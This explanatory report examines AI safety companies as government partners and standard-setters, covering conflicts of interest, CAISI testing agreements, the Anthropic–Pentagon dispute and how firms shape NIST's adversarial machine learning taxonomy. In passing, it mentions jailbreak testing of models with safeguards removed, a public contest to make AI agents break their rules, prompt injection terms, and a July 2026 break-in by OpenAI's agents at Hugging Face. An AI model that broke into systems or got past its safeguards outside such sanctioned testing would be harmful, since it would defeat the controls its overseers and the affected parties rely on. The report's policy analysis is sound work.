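# AI safety companies as government partners and standard-setters: influence, conflicts of interest and precedents

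## Who the safety companies are and how standards come to bind

An AI safety company is a private firm whose main stated business is making AI systems safer or testing whether they are safe. Several of these firms also advise governments, test models with government scientists and help write technical standards, so they help create demand for what they sell. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an American start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, using other software as tools. In July 2026, AIUC wrote to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, and asked it to include independent review of high-risk AI systems in its guidance for financial institutions. An assessor such as AIUC could carry out that review for a fee.

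The guidance has no legal force. According to the consultation record of the FSB (2026), the board published a draft on 10 June and took comments until 22 July. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* proposed that people independent of a system's developers and operators should review its tests and controls. These reviewers could be an institution's own control staff or "a qualified external assessor". AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance and said it had therefore kept its proposals vendor-neutral. It also used the control numbers of its own standard, AIUC-1, in a worked example, and emailed the board that standard's full list of requirements. EthicAI, a British company that sells AI assurance, also submitted a *Response to Consultation*.

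A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as revenue, creates a risk that someone will perform a professional duty badly, whether or not they do. AIUC's revenue is such an interest. It matters little when AIUC responds to an open consultation, where everyone expects respondents to argue their own case, but much more when AIUC certifies a system that other people rely on.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. It means that an industry has caused a lasting shift in its regulation, away from the public interest and towards its own. The term does not fit safety companies well, because a company that sells tests gains from strict testing rules, while developers, the companies that train and release AI models, bear much of the cost. Their interests align when developers are the safety company's customers or shareholders, as they often are.

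### Sellers, certifiers, non-profits and developers

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its products include one that automatically attacks AI models to find weaknesses and another that blocks dangerous behaviour while a model is in use, so it can sell protection against the problems its testing finds. The company has more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to its announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led its $40 million funding round in May 2026. The investment arm of Snowflake, a data company that builds Gray Swan's protection into its own platform, also took part.

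Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and sells tools for inspecting and changing models. It describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its investors include Anthropic, which joined the funding round described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire raised a further $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among its partners. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI has since considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded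 assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations chosen to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within. Goodfire is therefore part-owned by Anthropic and has an assessment role at Anthropic's main rival, which has also considered buying it.

Two other sellers have comparable ties. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and has done so for OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Scale AI became known for preparing training data for developers and also runs model evaluations. Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

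AIUC belongs with the insurers and certifiers. Its customers are companies that sell AI agents and want to reassure buyers. It started with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman's fund NFDG. Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the individual investors.

The non-profit evaluators, which test models or examine developers' safety practices, have no shareholders to pay. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR, which investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said it takes no funding from the leading developers. Transluce is a registered charity that builds software for examining how AI agents behave. It says on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that both developers and governments have used its tools. FAR.AI is a research charity, but it explains in *We are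 committed to transparency* that it charges for consulting so as not to subsidise private companies, and gives discounts to public bodies and other non-profits.

Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their users, operated under a charity's sponsorship until January 2026. It then became a for-profit public benefit corporation, raised money from investors led by the venture fund 50Y, and set up a separate team to sell monitoring software for AI agents. It still evaluates models for the leading developers. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work would be hard to meet as a non-profit, and wrote of the market for AI safety: "We actively intend to build out and shape this market." To protect its mission, it reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first. Citations that describe Apollo's past work as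 that of a non-profit should give the date.

Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company, but it is a developer whose revenue comes from selling its Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in it. When Anthropic advises a government on testing rules, it is also a company the rules would cover, a customer of Gray Swan and a shareholder in Goodfire.

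### The bodies on the other side of the table

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance. It houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI and, before June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, test models for national-security risks, help industry write voluntary standards and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government. Independence can also be in doubt on the government side. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally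 to a White House office.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science and technology ministry, tests models and researches their risks but does not regulate. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrotechnical matters, write the technical standards that the Commission requests to support that Act. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes standards for use worldwide. All three are private associations, and company employees do much of their drafting.

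### From a draft to a duty

A standard is a written specification of what a product, test or process must satisfy. Anyone may write the first draft. AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a set of more than fifty controls that cover, for instance, whether an agent can use a payment tool without permission. The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1, a December 2025 standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. A private firm has the most freedom at the drafting stage, because the author chooses the vocabulary and decides what to measure.

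A standards body can turn a draft into a consensus standard. At ISO, national members nominate experts to a committee, the committee circulates drafts for comment, and the members vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. "Consensus" here means that no important party keeps up its opposition, so a text can pass despite some objections. A company takes part by having employees sit as national experts and by commenting on drafts. It can also bypass the committee and offer its own document directly to buyers, as AIUC has done.

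A private draft or consensus standard becomes binding only when a law, a contract or a court relies on it. A legislature can write a particular edition into a statute. The EU uses a looser device called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. A company may prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself, so for many the standard becomes the rule in practice.

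Contracts work faster. A bank can refuse to buy an AI agent that lacks a certificate, and an insurer can charge more to cover it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to include audit requirements in their own purchasing. They also point out that an audit can help a company show after an accident that it took reasonable care. A private firm can lobby for a standard to be cited, make it a condition of insurance, or profit from both as a supplier. Jake Flomenberg, whose firm Wing co-led the investment in Gray Swan, writes in *Investing in Gray Swan* of the moment when an industry standard turns an optional tool into "a required budget line item".

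Even a political pledge can create demand for auditors. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which each would hire an "independent external auditor" to check its internal controls. According to the accord, it might later make sense to turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor may therefore be hired a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place, which would give it a chance to help write them.

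Once a standard becomes binding, somebody must assess whether a company meets it. Much of a certificate's value depends on who sets the scope of the assessment and who picks the assessor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser found that AIUC-1 leaves both choices to the company seeking the certificate. He notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides which of its products to submit, and that the vendor then chooses among auditors who compete for repeat business.

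The last link is accreditation, a formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do the work. Comparing AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, shows how many of these positions one firm can hold.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | A committee of national experts | AIUC |
| Assesses the company | A certification body | Auditors collect evidence; AIUC runs the technical tests |
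| Issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| Accredits the assessor | A national accreditation body | AIUC |
| Sells insurance tied to the certificate | No part of the scheme | AIUC |

Zeltser compares the AIUC arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it loses money if an agent it has certified causes damage. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself bears and on whether the policy covers the harm.

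### Why governments turn to outside firms

Some governments test models themselves. Brundage and colleagues credit the British institute and CAISI's predecessor with finding faults before release, which developers then fixed, but they argue against leaving the work mainly to the state. They write that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new kinds of model, and that testers need long access to confidential material. They also see a danger in concentrating oversight in one institution. They propose that private auditors do the work under public supervision. Governments would set minimum requirements for the auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent audits.

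Employees of AIUC, Apollo, METR, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions co-wrote the paper, and all five organizations could find work in such a system. The paper notes that these employers, and most of the authors themselves, do not necessarily endorse every claim.

The need for scarce skills and speed is a good reason for governments to look outside their own ranks, but the need for access to models is a weaker one. Developers grant access by private contract and can refuse a company as easily as a ministry. The paper itself reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. A legislature could instead give public inspectors a legal right of access. Without that right, a government that wants assessors with inside knowledge must choose from the few who already have access from developers.

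That shortlist has drawn complaints. As the White House left the industry to find ways of policing itself, some White House officials and some AI executives told Curi that the existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers. Alternatives include established contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to testing models. Qualified people are scarce, which is why governments turn to outside firms and also why so many of those people have worked for a developer.

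## Identify the partnership and what each side gets from it

Agencies and companies use the word "partnership" whether a company has a paid contract, lends staff or belongs to a group of several hundred organisations. A reader should first check what the two sides signed, because that largely determines who pays, who controls the results and which conflict-of-interest rules apply. Companies have some reason to be vague about the type of agreement. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a commercial blog post, describes a research agreement with CAISI as "a credible signal to regulators, customers, and investors".

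### Find the legal instrument

Identifying the partnership starts with the signed text or, if the agency will not release it, the name the agency gives the agreement. If public money goes to the firm, a spending database should show a procurement contract or a grant. If not, the agreement may be a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what two sides intend to do, or a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a US federal laboratory does joint research with an outside organisation. The two sides may also be linked through staff on loan or seats on advisory committees. A firm can have several of these arrangements at once, so a researcher needs to identify what each side gets from each one.

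The table gives the usual position in US federal practice. The wording of a particular agreement can change it.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns the results | What the public sees | Who can end it | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU | Each side bears its own costs | Depends on the text | Often only an announcement | Usually either side | Conflict law for officials; none for the firm |
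| CRADA | The partner may pay the agency; the agency gives staff and equipment but no money | Each side keeps its own inventions; the partner can license the agency's | The agency may withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years | Usually either side | Conflict law for officials, plus agency guidelines for such deals |
| Consortium membership | Members, in staff time and sometimes fees | Depends on the shared agreement | Member list and joint publications | A member can leave; the agency can close the group | Usually as for a CRADA |
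| Procurement contract | The agency | Often the contractor, with broad rights for the agency | The award and its value, often not the work | The agency, at its convenience | Organisational conflict rules for the firm |
| Grant | The agency | The recipient, with a licence for the agency | The award and often the research | The agency, on grounds set in the award | The recipient must disclose conflicts |
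| Secondment | Either employer, or both | Usually the agency, for official work | Often nothing | Either employer | Depends on the person's legal status |
| Advisory seat | The member's employer or the agency | The agency | Charter, members and most papers | The agency | Depends on whether the member serves as an expert or a representative |

Unpaid partnerships can need closer scrutiny than paid ones, because the strictest conflict-of-interest rules for firms come with procurement contracts. A federal contracting officer must look for organisational conflicts of interest, which arise from a firm's contracts, products or owners. The officer may, for example, bar a company that wrote a specification from bidding to supply it. These rules do not cover an MOU or a CRADA, because the agency is not buying anything. Criminal law still forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial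 interest, but no comparable rule stops a company from helping an agency develop a testing method for free and then selling products built around it.

The rules for staff on loan to a federal agency depend more on their legal status than on their job title. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and qualifying non-profits lend staff to federal agencies, but excludes for-profit companies. Staff lent under the Act must follow federal conflict-of-interest law. A guest researcher usually stays on the home employer's payroll and is not a federal employee. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI planned in December 2025 to bring in experts through federal jobs, guest arrangements and work with non-profits.

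A similar distinction applies to advisory committees. Members whom an agency appoints for their personal expertise normally have to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules, but members who represent an industry do not, because everyone expects them to argue the industry's case. If an AI safety company's chief executive sits on a committee, the terms of appointment show which kind of member the executive is.

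### The testing agreements with developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the government access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on testing them. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March that developers who sign the centre's memoranda give it privileged access, and that the two sides share results in confidence. Developers also waive their terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it past its safeguards. The terms would otherwise forbid this.

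Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that the centre announced on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still have the skill to do so, and a determined attacker might find a way past the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

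It is less clear which of these terms cover OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships", which it had renegotiated, but it named neither company. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the earlier deals as being with the same three developers, although the August 2024 announcement concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's March presentation lists "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", which could mean three developers or three kinds of partner. Anyone who needs to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has agreed to classified testing could ask for the current text of their agreements.

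NIST has announced no payment in either direction under these agreements. Developers take part voluntarily, so they can stop supplying models without breaking a law. The centre shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards, and uses them to improve its own methods. The procurement rules on organisational conflicts of interest do not apply.

The partnership's weak point is publication. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so such testing need not be secret. The centre's more recent public assessments include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models. NIST tasks the centre with leading "unclassified evaluations", but the May agreements also allow for classified ones, whose findings a developer could not publish.

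A company's statement that "CAISI tested our model" shows only that the company gave the centre access, not that the model passed, since the centre issues no certificate and outsiders usually cannot see what it found. A buyer or journalist should ask which version the centre tested, with which safeguards, and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

### Research partners, sellers and the consortium

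The centre works with evaluators and researchers through CRADAs and data transfer agreements, which set conditions for lending data. NIST's March presentation lists partners including METR, Scale AI, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. The agreements give the centre company data for tracking the spread of AI and private benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that their owners keep secret so that developers cannot train models on them. They also let the centre share benchmarks it has improved. NIST lists the partners as a group, so readers cannot tell which partner supplies what.

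Scale AI's work with the US AI Safety Institute shows how a partner's interests can change after an agreement is made. In February 2025, Scale announced that the institute had selected it as its first third-party evaluator. Developers could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Four months later, Meta bought a stake that made it the largest outside owner of Scale, so Meta's rivals had reason to ask who could see their results. An agency that classifies a partnership at the start has to classify it again when the partner's ownership changes.

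In 2025 Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute as co-organiser. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Both organisations obtained evidence about a large number of real attacks, and Gray Swan also gained the institute's name on the event. That is a reasonable exchange, but the company's buyers should not treat the institute's involvement as an official finding that its products work.

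Non-profits can gain from research agreements too. On 27 March 2026 the centre announced one with OpenMined, a charity that makes open-source software for computing on data that the owners will not hand over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that a developer wants to protect its model, while an evaluator wants to protect its test questions or its subjects' data. OpenMined's software is meant to let them run the test without either revealing its confidential material. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards. OpenMined has no shareholders, but it would gain users, and probably donors, if a standard assumed the use of its approach.

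Membership of the NIST AI Consortium is much weaker evidence of a working relationship. In March 2026 more than 290 organisations belonged to it under the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST has described six task groups for the consortium, each covering a different part of AI measurement and evaluation. A company that mentions its membership in a sales brochure should be able to name its group and say what it contributed.

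Britain and the EU use similar agreements and contracts under different rules. The British government published its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and neither is legally binding. If the UK institute buys testing instead, the Procurement Act 2023 requires it to identify and reduce conflicts of interest, and to exclude any bidder whose conflict gives it an unfair advantage that cannot be removed. Also in 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with the AI Act, including work on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. EU rules allow the Commission to reject a bidder whose other interests could harm its work. A conflict matters more in such a contract than in voluntary research with CAISI, because the EU AI Office could rely on the contractor's findings when it enforces the Act against a developer.

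### What the firm and the agency gain

Money is often the smallest part of what a firm gains. A partner in a CRADA cannot receive federal funds through it, but it learns early what the agency wants to measure and how. That knowledge can be valuable elsewhere in government. In March 2026, NIST announced a partnership between the centre and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies (NIST, 2026). They planned to develop guidelines for assessing AI systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring performance afterwards. A company whose benchmark influenced the centre's methods could find federal buyers asking for something close to its own product.

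The firm also gets government contacts and a government partner it can name to customers. The centre chairs a task force on national-security testing that includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Without the partnership, a small company that sells tests would need years to meet the relevant people in all of them.

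The agency gets models, data and skills that it could not easily afford. The centre has $10 million a year, while Gray Swan raised four times as much in a single funding round. In its March presentation, NIST asked the advisory committee how to speed up partnerships and the recruitment of AI researchers. But the centre has also built a simulated set of office software to test whether attackers could take control of AI agents, and a system that automatically searches for stronger attacks. These tools make it less dependent on any one seller.

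An agency's bargaining power depends on what it could still do if the partner left. Losing one of 290 consortium members would change little. If a developer left, the centre would lose early access to that developer's models, and it has no legal power to demand that access. Losing an evaluator with the only good benchmark for a particular danger would fall between these cases, because the centre could build a replacement, but that would take time.

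Industry has supported the centre. After the May agreements, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, welcomed CAISI as "the right institutional home" for this work and stressed its voluntary nature. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. Both may well be right that it needs strengthening, but they are also supporting an agency that tests their products, or their members' products, and has no power to stop a release.

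### Check the agency's own independence

The government can also have a conflict of interest in the agreement. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, relying on two former officials, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the two former officials knew of the conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

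An earlier report broadly supports this. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information's sources also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. All the sources are anonymous, but they include White House and Commerce Department officials and former government officials, which makes the basic story more credible.

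Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The reporting line alone does not show which is more likely, but the centre's recent history gives the critics the stronger case. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since acted as director as well. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

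The mandate creates a second tension. NIST asks the centre to test industry's models for dangers, and also to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If the centre found that an American model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack, publishing the finding would serve its testing role, but a European regulator could cite it as grounds for stricter rules on American companies. That risk could affect what the centre publishes even if every official acts in good faith.

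This conflict of interest is part of the agency's design, so a rule against officials owning shares in developers would not remove it. Anyone relying on the centre's work should find out who can delay a report and whether the evaluators can record disagreement with the published version. A British or European agency that receives CAISI's results should also ask for the underlying test data so its own staff can repeat the analysis.

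### How a government customer can put pressure on a firm

Companies that work with a government depend on it for more than contract revenue. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the negotiations failed.

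In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act gives a company 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review its exclusion, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic did so on 9 March and challenged the other designation in a federal court in San Francisco. President Trump had also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

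The courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

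On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation and cause the operation to fail. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

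The practical result is similar to what MeriTalk described in April, after the first provisional rulings. Anthropic cannot take Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work. Contractors can still use it for other purposes, and other agencies can still deal with the company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the original contract. The Pentagon's leverage came from its influence over other customers, which a contract's price does not reflect.

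The Anthropic dispute was about limits on how a customer could use a model, not about publishing unwelcome test results. But a company that sells evaluations could face similar pressure from a ministry that is its main customer, and it would have far less revenue to fall back on. A conflict check on such a company should cover what share of its income comes from government, directly and through contractors, and whether its contract allows it to publish findings the customer dislikes.

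### What the White House asks of outside evaluators

The White House has two voluntary schemes for advanced AI, which give outside evaluators very different roles. A company may refer to either as "the White House agreement". The first is a testing framework under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The second is an accord that six companies signed in September.

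The framework is mainly an arrangement between developers and the government. Officials use a classified process to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may consult the government on that question, then give it access to the model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government may choose those partners together. The order also permits officials to share assessments with researchers where appropriate.

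An outside evaluator might therefore take part as a trusted partner, but only with the approval of the developer whose model it wanted to examine. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether the government might still use early access to win concessions from developers. After the Pentagon dispute, that is a reasonable question about any voluntary arrangement with a powerful customer.

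The details are still not public. The administration finished the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it while developers of open-source models were largely left out, and that a coalition from left and right wanted it published. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key ones. Unlike a rival evaluator, firms that have seen the framework can prepare for its tests. Officials who want fair competition for this work should publish at least the unclassified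 criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The accord gives evaluators a clearer job as the external auditors that each company has promised to hire. A committee of each company's board is to review the auditors' reports. The signatories represent Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft is not among these companies, though it has a testing agreement with CAISSI. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

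Under the accord, the auditor signs a private contract with the developer, which pays it, and the auditor reports to the developer's board. In the table's terms, this is not a government partnership for the auditor. Federal rules on organisational conflicts apply only if the auditor also works for the government under a contract that makes it subject to them. An evaluator could therefore do research with CAISSI on how to test models while a developer paid it for an audit under the accord, and neither agreement would automatically require it to tell CAISSI or the developer about its work with the other.

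## Trace how a company can shape a standard

A company can influence a standard through the choice of subject, the first draft, the definitions, the comments, the vote and the interpretation of the finished text. The stages before the vote often matter more than the vote itself, although disputes tend to centre on the vote, because a committee usually amends the text it is given and seldom starts again. Influence over interpretation is easy to miss because the standard already looks finished.

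To trace a company's part, start from the published text and look for a record at each point.

| Stage | What a company can do | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Propose the work and promise staff to do it | The proposal and the names of its backers |
| First draft | Supply text, often from its own reports | The earliest draft, with its authors' employers at the time |
| Definitions | Settle what counts as an attack, a model or a test | Changes to the glossary between drafts |
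| Comments | Ask for additions, deletions and exceptions | The comment log, with the reply to each comment |
| Vote | Take a seat or recruit other voters | The list of voters, their employers and the result |
| Interpretation | Put a question to the committee, or answer one | The question, the answer and the names of those who drafted both |

US agencies usually publish the comments they receive, but ISO and the European standards bodies share most working papers only with committee members. An outsider may have to ask a national standards body or a sympathetic committee member for them.

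### The subject and the first draft

At ISO, a new project normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, and four or five of them must also nominate experts to do the work. The need for experts favours companies that can spare an employee for two or three years. A national body with few experts of its own will often welcome one whose employer pays.

Through its Zero Drafts project, NIST has started to write some first drafts of standards itself. It collects views, writes a preliminary text and passes it to private standards bodies, which may change it. One subject is the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems, for which NIST first published an outline for comment. A few pages of comments at that stage can determine which chapters the standard has, while a comment on a nearly finished draft usually changes only a phrase.

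The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that the leading developers support, responded to the outline in September 2025 by asking NIST to put guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in a separate appendix, based on practices such as those in the Forum's own technical reports. It also recommended sending the result to SC 42, the committee that writes international AI standards for ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. If NIST and SC 42 both agreed, the developers' account of how to test their models could become the basis of an American draft and then of an international standard.

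The Forum had a sound technical reason for asking. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so a tester can specify in advance what it should do. Nobody can do that for a model that answers questions on any subject, so instructions for testing the X-ray program would work poorly for the general model. The Forum's members also have more experience testing such models than almost anyone else.

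Several of the requests also have commercial consequences. The Frontier Model Forum wanted the standard to explain "marginal risk", the danger an AI system adds to what people could already do with other tools. This is a sensible measure, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little, but the result depends on what testers compare the model with. If they compare it with rival models already on sale, then once one company releases a model with a dangerous ability, later models with the same ability will look safer. Whether the standard has this effect will depend on which comparisons NIST's next draft allows.

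The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish between a model and a system, which is the model together with its filters and other safeguards. A system can pass a test that its model would fail on its own. The Forum reasonably wanted suitable tests for both, but a standard that let the developer choose only the system test would be much easier to satisfy.

The Forum also asked whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets a standard, or only testing during development. NIST's answer will affect how much work certifiers can expect. The Forum's list of what outside assessors do includes confirming a developer's internal tests, bringing independent methods and adding to the developer's capacity, but none of these tasks gives the assessor a say in whether the developer releases the model.

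The letter is evidence of what developers wanted. Finding out what they got requires a comparison with NIST's later text.

### Who defines the terms

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST's report on it, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts the attacks into categories and defines the field's vocabulary. The report imposes no requirements, but its vocabulary is intended to inform other standards and future guides to AI security. For example, anyone who later writes a requirement to protect a model against "indirect prompt injection" (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) can take the term from the report.

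Two employees of Robust Intelligence, which sold software for testing and protecting AI models, helped write NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The January 2024 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) has four authors: Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence. The March 2025 edition keeps all four and adds Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of its American counterpart. By then Cisco, the networking company, had bought Robust Intelligence. NIST put a corrected file online on 1 April 2025 to update the affiliations after recent acquisitions, and the title page now places Fordyce and Anderson at Cisco.

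Robust Intelligence supplied two of the four authors in 2024. The same two people were among the six authors in 2025, but by then they worked at Cisco, so a journalist who checks only the current title page will not find the name Robust Intelligence. Anyone tracing influence should look at every edition and record each author's employer at the time of writing.

The company publicised its connection with NIST. Robust Intelligence (2024) announced its co-authorship in a blog post, and its web page *Adversarial ML Taxonomy* offered the NIST report as a download "co-authored by Robust Intelligence and Northeastern University". After the second edition, Cisco wrote in a post that Robust Intelligence and the British institute had "partnered" with NIST. The post's summary of the defences against direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types the harmful instruction, includes "a real-time prompt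 injection detection solution", a type of product that Cisco sells.

This does not show that the company bent the report towards its products. The same summary includes defences that a security company cannot easily sell, such as the way a developer trains its model, and a survey of defences would be incomplete without detection software. NIST also took public comments on a draft of the first edition. The company's clearer advantage is that its co-authors know the categories before competitors do, so it can arrange its products to match. Cisco points out that the second edition's index makes it easier for other documents to refer to particular attacks. If a buyer uses the index as a checklist, a seller whose product already follows it has less to explain.

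AI 100-2 is an agency publication that no committee voted on, so no balance rule applied to its authors. NIST could have reduced the concern by asking a competitor of Robust Intelligence to review the list of defences and publishing the competitor's comments.

### Committees and chairs in Europe

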